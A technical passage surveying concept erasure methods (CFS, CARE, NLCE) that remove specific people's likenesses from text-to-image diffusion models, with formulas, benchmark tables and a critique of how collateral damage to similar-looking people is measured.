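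The direction also responds to some descriptions of the person. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal from Elon Musk's name, while Bill Gates's name produced little. Using a separate direction for each position in the prompt may be a weakness, since an unusually structured prompt could put the name where the estimate is poor.

### Erasure minus damage

Shivam and colleagues removed the likenesses of eight people: the presidents Obama and Biden, the businessmen Musk and Bill Gates, the footballers Messi and Ronaldo, and the actors Johansson and Bradley Cooper. They tested each person with four neighbours and used the same nine generic prompts, such as "businessman", for all eight.

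To combine forgetting and preservation, they introduced the Adjacency-Weighted Unlearning Score. For each prompt $p$, it takes the share of the CLIP score that the edit removes, where $C_0$ is the score before the edit and $C_s$ the score after it:

$$\delta(p) = \max\left(0,\;\frac{C_0(p)-C_s(p)}{C_0(p)}\right)$$

The net score is the average of $\delta$ over the target's prompts minus its average over the neighbours' and generic prompts. If the CLIP score falls from 28 to 19.6 on the target's prompts and from 28 to 27.7 on the others, the averages are 0.30 and 0.01, so the net score is 0.29. The formula gives closer neighbours no extra weight.

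The face version replaces $\delta$ with the change in ArcFace embedding between the images before and after the edit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[1-\cos(f_s,f_0)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{neighbours}}\big[1-\cos(f_s,f_0)\big]$$

where $f_0$ and $f_s$ are the two embeddings. It omits the generic prompts. A third score, the LPIPS gap, does the same subtraction with LPIPS, neighbours and generic prompts included.

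The comparison covers six other methods. ESD, UCE and SLD appeared in earlier tests. SAeUron suppresses autoencoder features inside the U-Net, Concept Steerers subtracts a fixed vector from the text encoder's output, and One-Step applies a fixed vector inside the U-Net. For methods with adjustable strength, the three net-score columns use the setting that gave each method its best CLIP net score, and the last two columns use full strength.

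| Method | Net score, CLIP | Net score, faces | LPIPS gap | Erasure alone, CLIP | Damage alone, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 0.296 | 0.636 | 0.402 | 0.306 | 0.011 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.279 | −0.077 | 0.038 | 0.479 | 0.447 |
| ESD | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.051 | 0.394 | 0.132 |
| SAeUron | 0.233 | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.450 | 0.255 |
| UCE | 0.198 | 0.543 | 0.163 | 0.235 | 0.037 |
| One-Step | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.033 | 0.438 | 0.337 |
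| SLD | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

CFS ranks first on all three net scores. On the CLIP version, it leads Concept Steerers by only 0.017, which is small for a test with eight targets. Its lead on faces is much larger, although the other methods might have done better there with settings chosen for the face score. Shivam and colleagues picked CFS's layer and number of features by testing on Musk, one of the eight targets.

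A separate check used ArcFace to compare faces generated after the edit with the original model's images of the same people. The average similarity was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the neighbours. These averages cover only the 38 target faces and 56 neighbour faces that the software detected. It found no face in 20.8% of the targets' images (about 10 of 48) and 3.4% of the neighbours' (about 2 of 58). If those images counted as zero, the averages would be 0.127 and 0.734.

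The score of 0.160 is low enough to suggest that most of the likeness is gone. It is weaker evidence for some targets than for others, because the original model didn't draw all of them consistently. Across three prompt templates, the similarity between its images of the same person ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66, and at the low end there was hardly a stable face to forget.

The neighbours' score of 0.760 is about what Cooper and Farid found for two real photos of the same person. But the images before and after the edit share a prompt and starting noise, so an edit that changed nothing would score 1. The neighbours' faces have probably changed visibly but remain recognisable on average.

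General image quality changed little. Averaged over the eight edits, FID on 10,000 COCO captions rose from 15.71 to 16.11, and the CLIP score on them fell from 27.39 to 26.95. These captions rarely name anyone, so the projection should usually have little to remove.

### What a net score hides

A net score of 0.3 can mean erasure of 0.3 with no damage, or erasure of 0.75 with damage of 0.45. The last two columns of the table show that four of the six other methods erased more than CFS at full strength, but CFS has the highest net score because those four did at least 12 times as much damage. An actor who wants their face gone might prefer ESD, which has an erasure score of 0.394 compared with 0.306 for CFS, but CFS is clearly better for the actor's colleagues. Subtracting damage from erasure gives the two equal weight, which is a value judgement.

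The CLIP version can also rank two methods differently from the faces themselves. Shivam and colleagues ran the same bounded projection without the autoencoder, directly on the vectors at layer 9:

| Version | Erasure | Damage | Net score, CLIP | Similarity of neighbours' faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the autoencoder | 0.387 | 0.0065 | 0.381 | 0.848 |
| Without it | 0.399 | 0.0078 | 0.391 | 0.722 |

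The simpler version has the higher net score, yet it changed the neighbours' faces considerably more. CLIP barely registered this, probably because a slightly different man in the same suit matches the prompt about as well. Anyone choosing by the paper's main score would have dropped the autoencoder, the component that protects neighbours best. (These figures come from a separate test and aren't comparable with the averages for the eight targets.)

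Generic prompts dilute the CLIP version further. If the four neighbours and nine generic prompts were weighted equally, the neighbours would make up less than a third of the damage term. An edit could harm all four with little penalty, as long as the images for generic prompts such as "man in black suit" and "SpaceX rocket launch" stayed the same.

Averaging over neighbours can also hide severe damage to one of them. Four neighbours at 0.76 each have the same mean as three at 0.95 and one at 0.19, but in the second case one person has practically disappeared from the model. When forgetting is measured, any change to the target's face raises the face score, even if the new face is distorted, and an image with no face has no embedding to compare. The separate similarities, the missing faces and the result for the worst-affected neighbour are therefore more informative than the net score.

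### CARE: removing what the target doesn't share

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (July 2026) works with the value vectors in cross-attention, which carry a word's content into the picture. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the target's value vector $t$ and removes whatever part of a prompt's value vector points the same way. But when the target is Bruce Lee, part of $t$ represents human faces in general, and removing that part damages pictures of everyone.

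CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, first records the value vectors of a few concepts to protect, usually six, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $B$. It then removes a different direction:

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

$M$ is the number of protected concepts, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ where the protected concepts are strong. A very large $\gamma$ makes the protected concepts irrelevant, and the method becomes AdaVD again.

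This example uses two dimensions, the first for faces in general and the second for Bruce Lee in particular. His vector is $(1, 1)$, and the protected people are all at $(1, 0)$. With $\gamma=0.2$, the matrix to invert has 1.2 and 0.2 on its diagonal, so $d = (1/1.2,\;1/0.2) = (0.83,\;5)$, which points almost entirely along the second dimension. The table shows what is left when each edit applies in full.

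| Person | Before | After AdaVD | After CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.81, −0.14) |
| Somebody else | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.97, −0.16) |

AdaVD erases Lee's face and half of the other person's. CARE removes the features specific to Lee, leaving him with a generic face, and barely changes anyone else.

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured FID separately for each retained celebrity, so the table shows whose images get worse after a removal. SPM, one of the methods compared, trains a small adapter for each concept.

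| Removed | Images of | Concept ablation | MACE | SPM | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | Marilyn Monroe | 57.8 | 74.8 | 26.9 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Bruce Lee | Melania Trump | 41.0 | 68.8 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Bruce Lee | Anne Hathaway | 41.0 | 75.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Bruce Lee | Tom Cruise | 53.5 | 71.2 | 28.5 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Bruce Lee | 67.0 | 76.2 | 32.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
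| Marilyn Monroe | Melania Trump | 51.5 | 71.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Anne Hathaway | 58.6 | 74.9 | 22.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Tom Cruise | 54.1 | 73.1 | 19.3 | 9.3 | 4.5 |

CARE changed each retained person less than any other method did. It also erased Lee and Monroe more completely than AdaVD did, with CLIP scores of 18.4 against 20.7 for Lee and 17.7 against 19.9 for Monroe. Concept ablation has identical scores for Trump and Hathaway, which is probably a copying error.

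An FID of 75 after a MACE edit means that the pictures of Anne Hathaway changed a great deal, but they may still show her. Her CLIP score fell only from 31.96 to 31.91, and in MACE's own test the detector still recognised most retained celebrities after 100 removals. MACE retrains weights, which can change the composition produced from the same starting noise, while AdaVD and CARE make small corrections to an otherwise unchanged process. An FID of 4 doesn't guarantee a good likeness either, because FID can miss small changes in a face.

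When the target was Melania Trump, CARE improved on AdaVD for three of the four others, but Hathaway's FID rose slightly, from 6.5 to 6.9. The choice of protected concepts also mattered. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, protecting concepts related to him raised his CLIP score from 17.2 to 22.9, which means weaker erasure, and raised Tom Cruise's FID from 6.5 to 10.0. The paper's explanation is that protecting concepts too close to the target also protects the target. The cat's return in EraseBench is consistent with this, although the neighbours did benefit there.

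### Two people in one picture

Erasure can also affect people who appear beside the target, even if they don't resemble the target. If Elon Musk is the target and a user asks for "an image of Elon Musk and" another celebrity, the edit should replace only Musk's face. Localised erasure is meant to do this by acting only on the part of the image where the target appears.

GLoCE, an earlier method, erases a concept with a small adapter that switches on for the target. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that it could still harm similar concepts, such as other breeds of dog when the target is one breed. Their method, NLCE (March 2026), works in three stages and needs no training.

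NLCE begins with the key and value matrices, which it multiplies by

$$P = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F$$

$P_F$ picks out the part of a vector that lies in the target's direction, and $P_N$ the part that lies in the neighbours' directions. The second term removes the target, and the third adds back some of what was removed in the neighbours' directions. With a target at $(1, 0)$ and a neighbour at $(0.8, 0.6)$, plain removal ($\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$) moves them to $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6)$. Setting $\gamma=0.5$ instead gives $(0.32, 0.24)$ and $(0.26, 0.79)$, which partly restores both the neighbour and the target.

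The other two stages clean up what remains of the target. At each generation step, NLCE runs the U-Net once to find the parts of the image where attention to the target persists. It then runs it again with less attention in those parts, and sets the features in the worst-affected ones to zero.

The test on celebrities had three targets and ten methods. The GIPHY detector looked for both people in each picture.

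| Method | Target recognised (average) | Other person, Kendrick removed | Other person, Musk removed | Other person, Clinton removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLCE | 0.4% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| GLoCE | 0.7% | 94.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| SLD | 2.0% | 93.3% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| AdaVD | 0% | 72.7% | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| MACE | 6.0% | 78.0% | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| SPM | 21.1% | 43.3% | 72.7% | 58.0% |
| UCE | 0.7% | 58.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
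| ESD-x | 10.4% | 61.3% | 57.3% | 46.0% |
| RECE | 0.2% | 46.7% | 24.7% | 20.0% |
| ESD-u | 0.4% | 22.7% | 39.3% | 14.7% |

NLCE, GLoCE and SLD perform far better than the rest, and the differences among the three are too small to mean much. UCE kept nearly all other celebrities in *EMMA* when they appeared alone but lost over 40% of them here, so a retention test with one name per prompt would not have shown this loss.

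The table has no row for the original model, which may struggle to fit two named people into one picture. Removing one could make the other easier to generate, so 94% might be an improvement on the original model rather than a small loss.

The test also doesn't pair the targets with people who resemble them. The dog breed test comes closer. When Shi and colleagues removed the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the share of correct images for the other breeds fell from 100% to 42.6% with MACE, 79.1% with NLCE and 74.5% with GLoCE. NLCE still drew the retriever 16% of the time, and GLoCE 84% of the time. Two methods that performed equally on celebrities sharing an image performed very differently on lookalikes.

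### Who counts as a neighbour

The results of all these tests depend on which names the researchers choose. Shivam and colleagues chose theirs by hand, with some support from image similarity. For Obama, they picked Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln, all heads of government or state. The text encoder's ranking is quite different. Michelle Obama is nearest, with a similarity of 0.574, followed by Biden at 0.394, the actor Kerry Washington at 0.338 and David Cameron at 0.332.

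Only Biden is on both lists. Michelle Obama shares the target's surname, so an edit that acts on the tokens of "Barack Obama" also acts on part of her name. She is probably the person most exposed to the edit, but the test does not include her. Kerry Washington may rank high because her first and last names are both surnames of American politicians, a connection that someone listing Obama's peers would be unlikely to consider.

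The researchers use the mean reciprocal rank to measure how well the two approaches agree. A neighbour ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores 1/2, and one ranked tenth scores 1/10. The average for the 13 hand-picked neighbours among the 100 celebrities is 0.487. It would be about the same if every neighbour ranked second, or if half ranked first and the rest were far down the list.

CLIP's image similarity is also an imperfect measure of facial resemblance. Its embeddings place Bradley Cooper and Scarlett Johansson among the closest pairs, presumably because their photos share red carpets and studio lighting. NLCE chooses neighbours automatically by searching Wikipedia titles for similar terms, dropping abstract and little-read ones, and ranking the rest by CLIP's visual similarity. This saves work and avoids some personal bias, but it could miss lookalikes because the ranking may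 reflect setting and lighting as well as faces. A face recogniser is a better tool for measuring facial similarity, and Tok used one.

The choice of neighbour can change how a method is judged. After SPM removed Bruce Lee, FID was 7.8 for Melania Trump and 28.5 for Tom Cruise. If Trump had been the only neighbour tested, SPM would have seemed to do little more damage than AdaVD. Cruise is a male action star like Lee, but Marilyn Monroe is neither male nor an action star, and her FID was almost as bad at 26.9, so it is evidently hard to guess who will be affected.

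In the CFS test, the target direction comes from comparing the target's prompts with those of all the other celebrities in the collection. Any neighbour in the collection therefore helped define what the method should leave alone, while people outside it had no such protection. EMMA's random and similar groups offer a fairer design in this respect, and the two should stay separate because ESD's drop was much larger for the similar group.

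The damage also grows with the number of people removed, because more of the retained people then resemble someone who was removed. Gong and colleagues removed 10, 20 and then 50 celebrities. Recognition of the retained celebrities was 90.1% in the original model. It fell to 86.4%, 83.8% and 78.6% with MACE, and to 88.7%, 86.9% and 83.0% with GRACE. They report only averages, so the loss could be spread across all the retained celebrities or fall mainly on those who most resemble the people removed.
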